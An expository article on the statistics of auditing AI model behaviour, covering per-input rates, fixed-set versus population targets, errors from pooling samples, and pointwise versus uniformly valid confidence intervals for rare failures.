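# Combining Per-Input Measurements of Model Behaviour with Uniform Statistical Guarantees

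## What is measured on each input, and what an audit estimates

To audit an AI model, an auditor picks a behaviour, such as refusing a request or giving a wrong answer, runs the model on a set of test inputs and counts how often the behaviour occurs. The result is usually a single average. Two models with the same average can still behave very differently on individual inputs, and an auditor may want to claim more than an average, for instance that no group of inputs has a high error rate, or that the share of risky inputs stays small wherever the threshold for "risky" is set. Each of these is really many claims, one for each group or threshold. An ordinary error bar covers only one number, and the more error bars an auditor reports, the more likely it is that at least one misses the true value. Uniform guarantees, as statisticians loosely call them, control the error for all the claims at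 once. Applying them to an audit requires some care about what the audit measures on each input and which unknown quantity it estimates.

### The data

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. A careful audit therefore collects several outputs per input. Let $m$ be the number of inputs (prompts or test cases) and $n$ the number of samples (model outputs) drawn for each input. Sample $j$ on input $i$ receives a behaviour score $Y_{ij}$, which here is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not. If the behaviour occurs in $c_i$ of the $n$ samples on input $i$, its observed frequency is $\hat p_i = c_i/n$.

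That frequency estimates the per-input rate $p_i$, the probability that the model shows the behaviour on input $i$. The auditor cannot observe $p_i$ directly. If the true rate is 10%, an auditor who draws 20 samples will see no occurrences about 12% of the time, so seeing none on one input is weak evidence that the rate is zero.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, collected refusal data of roughly this shape, with 876 harmful prompts and 20 outputs per prompt from each of four fairly small language models. For one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, a judge model labelled 83.1% of all outputs as refusals, but on 32% of the prompts the label (refuse, partly comply or comply) changed at least once across the 20 outputs. Larsen used five random seeds at each of four temperatures, so the 20 outputs are not quite draws from one $p_i$. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words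 is, and the refusal rate may differ between temperatures. When Larsen switched to a different judge model, the 32% fell to 27.3%. So $p_i$ depends on the model, its settings and the scoring procedure, and an audit that changes any of these partway through estimates a mixture of different rates.

### Some statistical terms

The *standard error* of an estimate is the standard deviation of the estimates one would get by repeating the whole audit many times. A *confidence interval* is a range computed from the data, and its *coverage* is the probability that the range contains the true value. The textbook 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this interval contains the true value less than 95% of the time on small test sets.

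A *test* is a rule for deciding when the data contradict a hypothesis, for example the hypothesis that two models have the same average rate. One such rule rejects this hypothesis when the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The *false-positive rate* is the probability that the rule rejects a hypothesis that is true, and *power* is the probability that it rejects one that is false. High power can require many questions. In a worked example, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates that an evaluation needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. That figure assumes no noise within a question and a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the two models' per-question rates.

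### Same inputs or new ones

All of these definitions depend on the idea of repeating the audit. The auditor could do this by running the model again on the same $m$ inputs or by collecting $m$ new inputs of the same kind.

If the inputs stay the same, the natural thing to estimate is

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m p_i,$$

the average rate on exactly these inputs. This is a *fixed-set target*: it describes the inputs tested and nothing else. If the inputs stand in for a wider range of cases, the auditor wants $\mu = \mathbb{E}[p]$, the average rate over the distribution that produced them. That is a *population target*. The corresponding model in *Beyond the Singular* (2025) has two levels: an unknown distribution first produces a rate $p_i$ for each prompt, and the outputs on that prompt then follow that rate. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation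 Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, call the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

The right target depends on the claim. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, recommends the fixed-set target for reporting performance on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, and auditing a closed collection such as an exam item bank. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, thinks such cases are rather rare and gives the example of a driving test with public questions. Wang argues that on most evaluations, people care about the ability behind the score.

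Wang also gives an example of how much the targets can differ. Suppose model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, and each model always repeats its own answer when asked the same question again. B is certainly better on these 100 questions, but the gap is very weak evidence about other questions, because the number of questions a 50% model gets right in a fresh set of 100 has a standard deviation of 5.

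### The variance of the mean

Both targets have the same natural estimate, the mean of all $mn$ scores:

$$\bar Y = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{j=1}^n Y_{ij}.$$

Only its uncertainty differs. Start with the inputs held fixed. A single 0-or-1 score on input $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is largest at $p_i = 1/2$ and vanishes at 0 and 1. If the samples are independent, their variances add, and

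$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y \mid p_1,\dots,p_m) = \frac{1}{m^2n^2}\sum_{i=1}^m n\,p_i(1-p_i) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{mn},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the $m$ inputs.

Now let the auditor draw the inputs independently from a population. By the law of total variance, the total is the expected variance given the inputs plus the variance of the mean given the inputs. The first piece is the expression above, with $\mathbb{E}$ now taken over the population. For the second, the mean given the inputs is $\bar p$, an average of $m$ independent draws of $p$, whose variance is $\mathrm{Var}(p)/m$. Altogether,

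$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{mn} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{m}.$$

The number of samples $n$ appears only in the first term. Running the model more often on the same inputs therefore reduces the error due to randomness in its outputs, but not the error due to which inputs the auditor happened to collect.

An extreme case, which Ye also uses, shows the difference. Suppose $m = 1{,}000$, $n = 20$, and the model always shows the behaviour on half the inputs and never on the other half. Then $p(1-p) = 0$ for every input, so the fixed-set variance is zero and every repeat of the audit on these inputs returns exactly 50%. For the population target, $\mathrm{Var}(p) = 1/4$, so the variance is $0.25/1{,}000 = 0.00025$ and the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. The estimate varies because a fresh draw of 1,000 inputs might contain 516 "always" inputs, or 484.

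The 20,000 scores do not each come from their own independent input. Treating them as if they did, by pooling them into one binomial sample, gives a variance of $\mu(1-\mu)/(mn)$. The table compares the three calculations for three sets of rates, each with an average of 50%.

| Per-input rates ($m = 1{,}000$, $n = 20$) | Standard error, same inputs | Standard error, new inputs | Standard error, pooled |
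|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0 points | 1.58 points | 0.35 points |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.29 points | 0.96 points | 0.35 points |
| All at 1/2 | 0.35 points | 0.35 points | 0.35 points |

The pooled figure depends only on the average, so it is the same in every row. It is correct only in the last row, where all the inputs are alike.

### What pooling does on real data

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, under two prompts, and had LeetCode's judge accept or reject every program. They then compared the pooled interval with separate intervals for new problems and for the fixed problems. The pooled interval was too narrow for new problems by a median factor of 2.05 and too wide for the fixed problems by a median factor of 1.96. For GPT-4.1, the pooled 95% interval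 was 8.6 points wide, but it should have been 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 for the fixed problems.

Both errors follow from the identity $\mu(1-\mu) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$. Pooling divides this whole sum by $mn$, but the variance for the fixed set should leave out $\mathrm{Var}(p)$, and the variance for the population should divide $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ by $m$ alone. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of $\mu(1-\mu)$ that comes from $\mathrm{Var}(p)$. The pooled interval is then too wide for the fixed set by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$ and too narrow for the population by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}$. Zhou and colleagues' median $\rho$ was 0.744, and with $n = 5$ both factors are almost exactly 2. They match only because each problem was run five times. With 20 runs and the same $\rho$, the pooled interval would be nearly four times too narrow for new problems.

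The raw results reflect the high $\rho$. Averaged over the models, 79.7% of problems passed on all five runs or failed on all five, which is not far from the half-0, half-1 case. In simulations matched to three of the models, Zhou and colleagues found that the nominal 95% pooled interval almost always contained the fixed-set mean but contained the population mean only 60% to 72% of the time. If an auditor uses the fixed-set interval for a population claim, coverage is lower still, between 12% and 48%.

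These numbers come from one benchmark at a low temperature (0.3 for most of the models). A higher temperature, or more problems of medium difficulty, would raise $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ and lower $\rho$. The formulas apply to other audits, but the factor of two may well change.

### The population view and what later work adds

Miller's paper is an early statement of the population view for language-model evaluations. Miller assumes that the questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" and derives the two-term variance above from that assumption. Miller also warns against pooling. For rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, Miller shows that taking two samples per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, taking four cuts it by half, and no number of samples can cut it by more than two thirds.

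The paper gives two further warnings that apply to any audit. Inputs often come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text, so $m$ overstates the amount of independent information. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, allowing for clusters raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The paper also warns about lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. In Miller's example, a model with rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 becomes, at temperature 0, one with half its rates at 0 and half at 1. The noise within each question disappears, but $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The result for that fixed set of questions is now exact, though it describes a model with different settings, while the estimate for the population has a larger error that rerunning cannot reduce.

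Later work mostly qualifies this picture. The standard error that Miller recommends is valid for the population target but generally too large for the fixed set. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the report by Keller and colleagues, charts both kinds of interval for GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The simple-average intervals are much wider than valid fixed-set intervals. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on the wider population.

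The super-population is often hypothetical, because the inputs were not drawn from it at random. Zhou and colleagues took the newest LeetCode problems available, so even for problems released in that window they had a census rather than a random sample, and they call it an idealisation to treat the problems as a sample from a population. Most collections of harmful prompts are not random samples either, since people write or scrape them rather than sampling from the requests a deployed model will receive. If the inputs are unlike the cases of interest, a population interval describes the wrong population even when it is computed correctly.

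Miller's work was mainly theoretical. Wang took measurements and found that when two models answer the same questions, the noise from random outputs typically exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. Zhou and colleagues saw the opposite when they looked at one model at a time. The results differ because Wang measured differences between models. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the spread in difficulty cancels when one model's scores are subtracted from the other's.

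An auditor also needs more than one sample per input to claim the narrower fixed-set interval. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 inputs once each and sees the behaviour 500 times. The rates could be 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the rest, which would make the estimate of the fixed-set mean exact, or they could all be 1/2, which would give it a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The auditor cannot distinguish these cases from the data, so an interval that is valid in both has to be wide. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proves that any interval valid for every fixed set must have an expected width of order at least $1/\sqrt m$, even though the one-run average is exactly right for some fixed sets. A second sample on each input gives some information about how much the outputs vary, but estimating the spread of the $p_i$ well is harder.

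### Three senses of "uniform"

Everything so far concerns the mean. Auditors might want stronger guarantees, and the word "uniform" is used for these in three different senses.

- **Over distributions:** the worst coverage over a whole class of distributions approaches at least the stated level as the sample grows, so the auditor need not know which distribution produced the data (*uniform validity*).
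- **Over an index set:** one error probability covers every statement in a collection, such as one statement per input, per group or per threshold (a *simultaneous guarantee*).
- **Over time:** one error probability covers every moment at which the auditor might look at the results and stop (a *time-uniform guarantee*).

A method can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, Ye's intervals have at least the stated coverage for every possible set of rates $p_1,\dots,p_m$ and for every bounded summary of those rates at once, but the guarantee assumes that $n$ does not depend on the results as they come in.

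## How an average over inputs misleads

An auditor can estimate the mean rate $\bar p$ almost perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion, because very different sets of per-input rates $p_1,\dots,p_m$ can have the same mean. The auditor can also easily make the opposite mistake and read random noise in the observed rates as real differences between inputs.

### Changes that cancel

Suppose a developer retrains a model, and the refusal rate rises from 50% to 70% on half the inputs and falls from 50% to 30% on the other half. The mean stays at 50%. The new model is better on both halves if refusals rose on harmful requests and fell on harmless ones, and worse on both if the reverse happened. An auditor who looks only at the mean cannot tell these cases apart, even with more data.

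The change is also hard to detect one input at a time. With 20 samples per input before and after retraining, the standard error of the observed change on a single input is about 15 points, so a true change of 20 points does not clearly exceed the sampling noise. An auditor who sorts the inputs into harmful and harmless beforehand can detect it easily, because averaging over the 500 inputs in each half brings the standard error below 1 point.

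Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, report a case of this kind. They gave five language models short stories containing a causal trap, such as a hidden common cause that makes two things look causally linked, and asked whether a causal claim was justified. A second model then criticised the reasoning in a polite or an authoritative tone, and the first model could revise its answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the authoritative tone added 14.1 percentage points to the share of correct answers that the model abandoned and 11.2 points to the share of wrong answers that it corrected.

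These percentages have different denominators. Llama's accuracy before the critique was 40.7%, or about 92 right answers and 134 wrong ones out of 226 cases. The authoritative tone therefore made Llama abandon about 13 more correct answers and fix about 15 more wrong ones, a net gain of 2 cases, or less than 1 point of accuracy. The same tone raised the rate at which GPT-3.5 abandoned correct answers by 14.8 points but did not raise the rate at which it fixed wrong ones. With no extra corrections to offset the losses, GPT-3.5 ended up with about 15 fewer correct answers.

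Chang and Geng give no intervals to show whether the effect of tone is more than noise. Their pooled counts cover 226 cases per model, although they describe a set of 1,000. Over all five models, the authoritative tone raised the number of abandoned answers from 100 to 149 out of 518, and the number of corrected answers from 154 to 188 out of 612. If all these answers were independent, the increases would be about 3.6 and 2.2 standard errors. But the five models judged the same cases, so the answers are not independent and the evidence for the second increase is fairly thin. The results also depend on which model scores the answers. When Chang and Geng replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 as the judge, the net effect of critique on Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 30 more correct answers to 11 fewer.

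### Failures on a few inputs

A model that always fails on 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest has a mean failure rate of 1%. Whether that is acceptable depends a lot on which inputs are in that 1%, and the mean does not identify them.

The error of the mean can easily mask such a failure. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, 20 samples each and rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, the standard error for new inputs was 0.96 points. If ten inputs in such a test go from always passing to always failing, the mean moves by 1 point, hardly more than one standard error.

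The auditor may also miss the affected inputs. In a random sample of 100 inputs, the probability that none belongs to the affected 1% is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and running each input more often does not change this. If the auditor can collect 1,000 outputs, running 1,000 inputs once each will almost certainly sample an affected input, while running 100 inputs ten times each will do so only 63% of the time. But a single run per input has the drawbacks described earlier, so there is a trade-off between $m$ and $n$.

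A failure can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small open-weight models on five benchmarks under five prompt variants, with 500 questions for each combination. After each answer, the researchers asked the model to state its confidence as a number, and they recorded how often a parser could find a number in the reply. For Mistral-7B, this parse rate averages about 66% over the five benchmarks and four of the variants. From that average, a reader might conclude that the model complies about two thirds of the time on every benchmark and under each of those variants.

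The parse rate differed sharply between variants. Under one variant, a plain paraphrase of the question, it was 0.2% on a sentiment benchmark, 0.6% on news classification and 4.6% on a benchmark of logical inference between sentences. Under a variant with no explicit instruction, it was at least 95% on every benchmark. Sampling error cannot explain a gap this large, since Karmakar and Chatterjee's 95% interval for the sentiment figure runs from 0% to 0.6%. When they asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, the paraphrase variant's parse rate on the sentiment benchmark rose from 0.2% to 32.4%.

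### Repeated use

Suppose model A fails with probability 0.01 on every input, and model B always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the others. Both have a mean failure rate of 1%. Now suppose that users try each input $k$ times, with independent outputs. The expected share of inputs on which the model has failed at least once is

$$F(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

For $k=1$ this is just $\bar p$. For larger $k$ the models come apart quickly.

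| Attempts per input | Model A: inputs with at least one failure | Model B: inputs with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 1% |

A and B are the extreme cases for a mean of 1%. The function $1-(1-p)^k$ is concave in $p$, so for a given mean the average is largest when all the rates are equal and smallest when every rate is 0 or 1. In general,

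$$\bar p \;\le\; F(k) \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k.$$

An auditor who knows only that the mean failure rate is 1% can conclude only that between 1% and 63% of inputs will produce a failure within 100 attempts.

Neither model is better for every purpose. Someone trying to extract dangerous instructions needs only one success, and with model A they can get it on any request by retrying enough times. Model B is safe on 99% of requests however often the attacker repeats them, but it fails on the first attempt on the other 1%, including for people who meant no harm. Model B's failures are also easier to reproduce and probably easier to fix.

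As before, one output per input is not enough to tell the models apart. A second output on each failed input distinguishes them, because B fails every time and A fails 1% of the time.

The same formula affects how to read some published figures. Larsen found that the label changed on 32% of prompts, counting any prompt with at least one change in 20 outputs. With more outputs per prompt, this percentage could only stay the same or go up, even though the model had not changed.

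### The mix of inputs

The mean also depends on how many inputs of each kind the auditor includes. Suppose model A has an error rate of 10% on science questions and 30% on art questions, and model B has 20% on both. If 70% of the test questions are about science and the rest are about art, A's mean error is 16% and B's is 20%, so A looks better. B looks better when fewer than half the questions are about science. With 30% science questions, for example, A's mean error rises to 24% while B's stays at 20%.

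A reversal like this can happen only if each model is better on some kind of input. If A has the lower error rate on every kind, no mix can put B ahead, provided both models are given the same test. An auditor can therefore check whether a ranking depends on the mix by comparing the models on each kind of input separately.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) examines how often this matters in practice. The paper introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with 839,000 questions. A language model trained for the job labels each question by subject, required skill and whether it concerns a particular culture. The researchers ran 15 open-weight models on 32,954 English questions. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) ranked in the opposite order on science questions from their order on art and sports questions.

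Some of those swaps may be noise. Two equally good models would swap places about half the time by chance, and the main text gives no correction for this. The paper also compares models whose overall accuracies differ by at most 5 points. Their median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the median was 4.70 points when the researchers averaged the absolute gaps within each subject. Noise inflates this measure too, because two identical models would rarely score exactly the same on every subject, but it probably does not account for most of the gap. The gap was still 4.49 points when the researchers split the questions into just two groups, culturally general and culturally specific. Unless one of these groups is very small, its sampling error should be much less than 4 points.

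*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* tests the effect of the mix more directly. The researchers drew 100 test sets of 1,000 questions under each of four schemes, including one that copied the subject mix of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on model answers. They then compared each model's ranks between pairs of schemes, and 53.3% of these comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. This separates the effect of the mix from the luck of a particular draw. But the researchers chose how many test sets to draw, and with enough of them even a tiny shift in ranks becomes significant. The size of the effect is easier to judge from the accuracies, which for the average model varied by 3.39 points across the four schemes.

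### Unevenness as a single score

A breakdown by subject gives an auditor many numbers, which they may want to summarise in one. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose HARMONY, a measure of how evenly a model's performance is distributed over the parts of a benchmark. They form the parts automatically, by grouping questions on which the model's predicted answers look similar.

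Let part $g$ contain a share $w_g$ of the questions, let $a_g$ be the model's accuracy on it, and let $\bar a = \sum_g w_g a_g$ be the overall accuracy. Each of the $k$ parts gets a weight that shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the mean, and HARMONY is the normalised entropy of those weights:

$$K_g = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{a_g-\bar a}{b}\right)^2\right],\qquad q_g=\frac{w_gK_g}{\sum_l w_lK_l},\qquad H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{g=1}^k q_g\log q_g.$$

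$H$ is 1 when all the $q_g$ are equal and close to 0 when one part has nearly all the weight. The bandwidth $b$ is 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation of the accuracies or 0.02, whichever is larger.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed $H$ for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found large differences between benchmarks. They then removed questions that were very similar to others. Accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high HARMONY, such as the yes-or-no reading test BoolQ, but it shifted, often significantly, on those with low HARMONY, such as the medical benchmark PubMedQA. The comparison is slightly biased because they removed up to half the questions from low-HARMONY benchmarks and as few as 5% from high-HARMONY ones, though they also ran a separate check on the pruning rate.

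However, HARMONY does not reliably show whether the mean hides variation. If two parts of equal size have accuracies of 90% and 10%, both are 40 points from the mean, so they get equal weights and $H=1$, the highest possible value, although the mean of 50% describes neither part. If two parts have identical accuracies but one holds 90% of the questions and the other 10%, the mean equals the accuracy of each part, but $H$ is only 0.47.

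A few points of sampling noise can also produce the same $H$ as large real differences. Above its floor, $b$ grows in proportion to the spread of the accuracies, so multiplying every deviation from the mean by ten leaves $H$ unchanged. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intended $H$ to describe the shape of the distribution rather than the size of the differences. On a part with 50 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 5.7 points, well above the floor of 2. The main text describes no correction for this noise.

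### Noise that looks like variation

Suppose the behaviour has a rate of exactly 10% on every one of 1,000 inputs, and the auditor draws 10 samples from each. The probability of seeing it five or more times on a given input is

$$\sum_{c=5}^{10}\binom{10}{c}(0.1)^c(0.9)^{10-c} \approx 0.00163.$$

That probability is small, but there are 1,000 inputs. The probability that at least one of them shows an observed rate of 50% or more is $1-(1-0.00163)^{1000}$, or about 80%, even though every input has the same true rate. Ten fresh samples on such an input would show the behaviour once on average.

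Taking more samples per input reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. With 20 samples per input, under 1% of audits contain an input with an observed rate of 50% or more, but about 91% still contain one with a rate of 35% or more. To judge whether the worst input is unusual, an auditor has to compare its rate with the largest rate that noise alone would produce, which is the idea behind supremum statistics.

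Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all the noise either. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) had models solve arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes returned wrong values. When they repeated identical runs at temperature 0, one model's answers switched between right and wrong on 8% of the questions. An auditor who ran that model once under each of two prompts could mistake those switches for an effect of the prompt.

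Measures that subtract the lowest observed rate from the highest are especially prone to this error. Elkins and Chun (2026) used one in *Syntactic Framing Fragility* to study how wording affects moral judgements. They gave 23 models 14 dilemmas, each in four wordings, such as "They should rob the store" and "They should not rob the store", and drew 30 samples per wording. They counted disagreement with the negated statement as support for the action. Their index, the highest rate of support across the four wordings minus the lowest, averaged 0.52.

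The small open-source models supported the action 29% of the time when the prompt said "should" and 80% when it said "should not". The average, about 55%, is far from both rates. Elkins and Chun suspect that the models fail to process the word "not". But the models disagreed with 71% of the positive statements and 80% of the negated ones, so a general tendency to disagree might explain much of the gap. Either way, the models' apparent advice depends on how the user phrases the question.

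Sampling noise can raise the index even when wording has no effect. If a model supported an action exactly 50% of the time under all four wordings, 30 samples per wording would still give an average index of about 0.19. Elkins and Chun label values below 0.2 as robust, so many perfectly consistent cases would score too high to get that label. Noise alone cannot produce an average of 0.52, and they found a significant effect of wording in 61.9% of model-dilemma pairs after correcting for multiple tests. But they labelled 87% of pairs as moderately or highly fragile, so at least a quarter of all pairs got one of those labels without a significant effect. In a smaller test, the index was 0.80 at temperature 0 and 0.67 at the usual setting, which is further evidence that random sampling is not the main cause of the high values.

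Karmakar and Chatterjee measured a similar spread, the best minus the worst accuracy over four prompt variants, and computed bootstrap intervals by resampling the 500 questions. On the sentiment benchmark, Mistral-7B had a spread of 50 points (interval 44.8 to 54.6), and the smaller Phi-4-mini had a spread of 8.4 points (interval 5.0 to 12.0). The difference between these models is clearly more than noise. Small spreads are harder to interpret because best minus worst is biased upward, and resampling does not remove that bias. Each model also gave only one answer per question, which is too few to estimate per-question rates.

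Some variation comes from the scoring method rather than from noise or a change in the model's ability. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason step by step on a science benchmark, average accuracy fell from 79.6% to 14.2%. Their scorer read only the first character of each output, which was now usually the start of a sentence rather than an answer letter. After they made the models finish the same outputs with a single answer letter, accuracy was 80.8%. An interval around the 14.2% would have been quite narrow, since it covers only sampling error.

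### When the mean is the right target

For some questions the mean is exactly what the auditor needs. Suppose users will make $N$ requests, a share $u_i$ of them on input $i$, and each occurrence of the behaviour does the same harm $h$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total harm}] = N h\sum_{i=1}^m u_i p_i.$$

The sum is the mean rate, weighted by use. This holds whether the rates are all equal or each either 0 or 1, and by linearity of expectation the outputs need not be independent. Over 100,000 requests spread evenly over the inputs, models A and B from the repeated-use example both have an expected 1,000 failures. If some failures are worse than others, the auditor can replace $h$ with a separate $h_i$ for each input.

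The mean is also much easier to estimate than the individual rates. In the earlier example with every rate at 1/2, the mean's standard error was 0.35 percentage points, compared with 11 for the rate on a single input. A company that wants to forecast the number of complaints next month has little reason to look at the worst input.

The argument needs the shares $u_i$, and a standard benchmark rarely matches them. For a hypothetical English-language legal chatbot, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* averaged only over questions that combined legal knowledge with reasoning and free-form answers. The top model changed from Qwen3-Next-80B to Qwen3-30B. The score was still a mean, but over inputs closer to the intended use. This works only if the auditor can predict the use reasonably well. Attackers make that difficult because they will shift their requests towards whichever inputs the model fails on.

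For $\bar p$ to be a good guide, harm also has to add up across failures. If a single leaked set of instructions does nearly all the damage, ten leaks are not ten times as bad as one, and $F(k)$ is closer to what matters than $\bar p$. If the failures all fall on one group of users, many people would object even when the expected total harm is low.

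## Pointwise and uniform guarantees

When the mean is the right target, the auditor still needs an interval around it. Textbooks justify the usual 95% interval by proving that its coverage tends to 95% as the number of inputs grows. The proof holds for every rate strictly between 0 and 1, but the number of inputs needed to bring coverage close to 95% depends on the rate, which the auditor does not know. However large the test set, some rates are so low that the interval nearly always misses them.

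### The two definitions

Let $P$ be the distribution that produces the scores and $\theta(P)$ the quantity the auditor wants, here the mean rate $\mu$. Let $C_m$ be an interval calculated from $m$ inputs with a stated coverage of $1-\alpha$, and let $\mathcal P$ be the class of distributions that the auditor considers possible. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025), in *Can we have it all?*, set out several grades of guarantee, including these two:

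$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Pointwise:}\quad & \lim_{m\to\infty}\Pr\nolimits_P\{\theta(P)\in C_m\}=1-\alpha\quad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal P,\\
\text{Uniform:}\quad & \liminf_{m\to\infty}\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal P}\Pr\nolimits_P\{\theta(P)\in C_m\}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\inf$ (infimum) is the lowest coverage over the class, and $\liminf$ is the lowest level that this worst-case coverage keeps returning to as $m$ grows. Some statisticians call uniformly valid intervals "honest" (Kuchibhotla, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2022, *Median Regularity and Honest Inference*).

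Both definitions consider every distribution in the class and let the sample size $m$ grow, but in a different order. The pointwise guarantee fixes $P$ and then lets $m$ grow, so for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a sample size $m_0(P,\varepsilon)$ beyond which coverage is at least $1-\alpha-\varepsilon$. The uniform guarantee takes the worst $P$ at each $m$ before letting $m$ grow, so a single $m_0(\varepsilon)$ works for the whole class. Tibshirani, Rinaldo and colleagues (2015) give this as the practical difference in *Uniform Asymptotic Inference and the Bootstrap After Model Selection*. An auditor who does not know $P$ cannot determine $m_0(P,\varepsilon)$.

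If $\mathcal P$ contained only finitely many distributions, the distinction would not matter, because the auditor could use the largest of the required sample sizes. With infinitely many distributions, the required sample sizes may have no maximum.

Kasy (2015) shows in *Uniformity and the delta method* that an approximation holds uniformly exactly when it holds along every sequence $P_1, P_2, \dots$, with a possibly different distribution at each sample size. We can therefore prove that an interval is not uniformly valid by finding one sequence along which coverage stays too low. The sequence is a list of bad cases, one for each sample size $m$, and does not imply that the true rate changes as the auditor collects more inputs.

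### A rare behaviour

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 inputs once each, and the model fails with probability 1/1,000 on each run. The probability of seeing no failure is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.37.$$

When the auditor sees no failures, the observed rate $\bar Y$ and its estimated standard error $\sqrt{\bar Y(1-\bar Y)/m}$ are both 0. The normal interval $\bar Y\pm1.96\sqrt{\bar Y(1-\bar Y)/m}$ then shrinks to the single point 0 and misses the true rate of 1/1,000. The interval contains the true rate if the auditor sees between one and five failures, and six or more are very unlikely. Coverage is therefore about 63%.

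The pointwise theorem is still correct. If the rate stays at 1/1,000 and the auditor collects more inputs, coverage approaches 95%. But at any $m$, a rate of $1/m$ gives the same result as before, because $(1-1/m)^m$ is close to $e^{-1}\approx0.37$.

| Inputs ($m$) | Coverage if the rate is 1/1,000 | Coverage if the rate is $1/m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 63% |
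| 100,000 | 94% | 63% |

Coverage falls further at even lower rates. At a rate of $1/(10m)$, the auditor sees no failure about 90% of the time, and coverage is below 10%. Coverage approaches zero as the rate does, so its infimum over all rates between 0 and 1 is zero at every $m$.

The reliability of the normal interval depends on the expected number of failures, $m\mu$, so no fixed number of inputs is enough for every failure rate. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the auditor needs $m\mu$ to be about 3, which means 3,000 inputs for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 30,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

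Running each test input more times does not reveal the model's failures if it fails only on a few inputs and the test set contains none of them.

### Better intervals for a single rate

The normal interval collapses because it uses the observed rate to estimate its own standard error. The *Wilson interval* avoids this. It consists of all the rates $q$ that satisfy

$$|\bar Y-q|\le1.96\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{m}},$$

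so each candidate rate gets the standard error that it would imply. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the Wilson interval goes from 0 to 0.38%.

The Wilson interval still relies on a normal approximation. The *exact* or Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities instead. It contains every rate $q$ for which the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one and the probability of a count at least as low are both above 2.5%. After no failures in 1,000 runs, the interval is 0 to 0.37%, almost the same as Wilson's. Its coverage is at least 95% for every rate and every $m$.

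A third option is a Bayesian interval. The auditor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each rate seems before seeing the data, and then updates it with the data. With a uniform prior and $c$ failures, the updated distribution is $\text{Beta}(1+c,\,1+m-c)$, and the usual 95% interval cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end.

The coverage of all four intervals follows from the binomial distribution. For $m=1{,}000$ it is:

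| True rate | Normal | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 93% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 92% | 92% | 98% |
| 17 in 100,000 | 16% | 84% | 84% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 99% |

Only the exact interval's coverage stays above 95% throughout. The Wilson interval's coverage dips to about 84% when the expected number of failures is just under 0.18, because a single failure then makes the interval exclude the true rate. As $m$ grows, the dip occurs at rates closer to zero but does not get shallower, so the Wilson interval is not uniformly valid. Its worst-case coverage is still far better than that of the normal interval.

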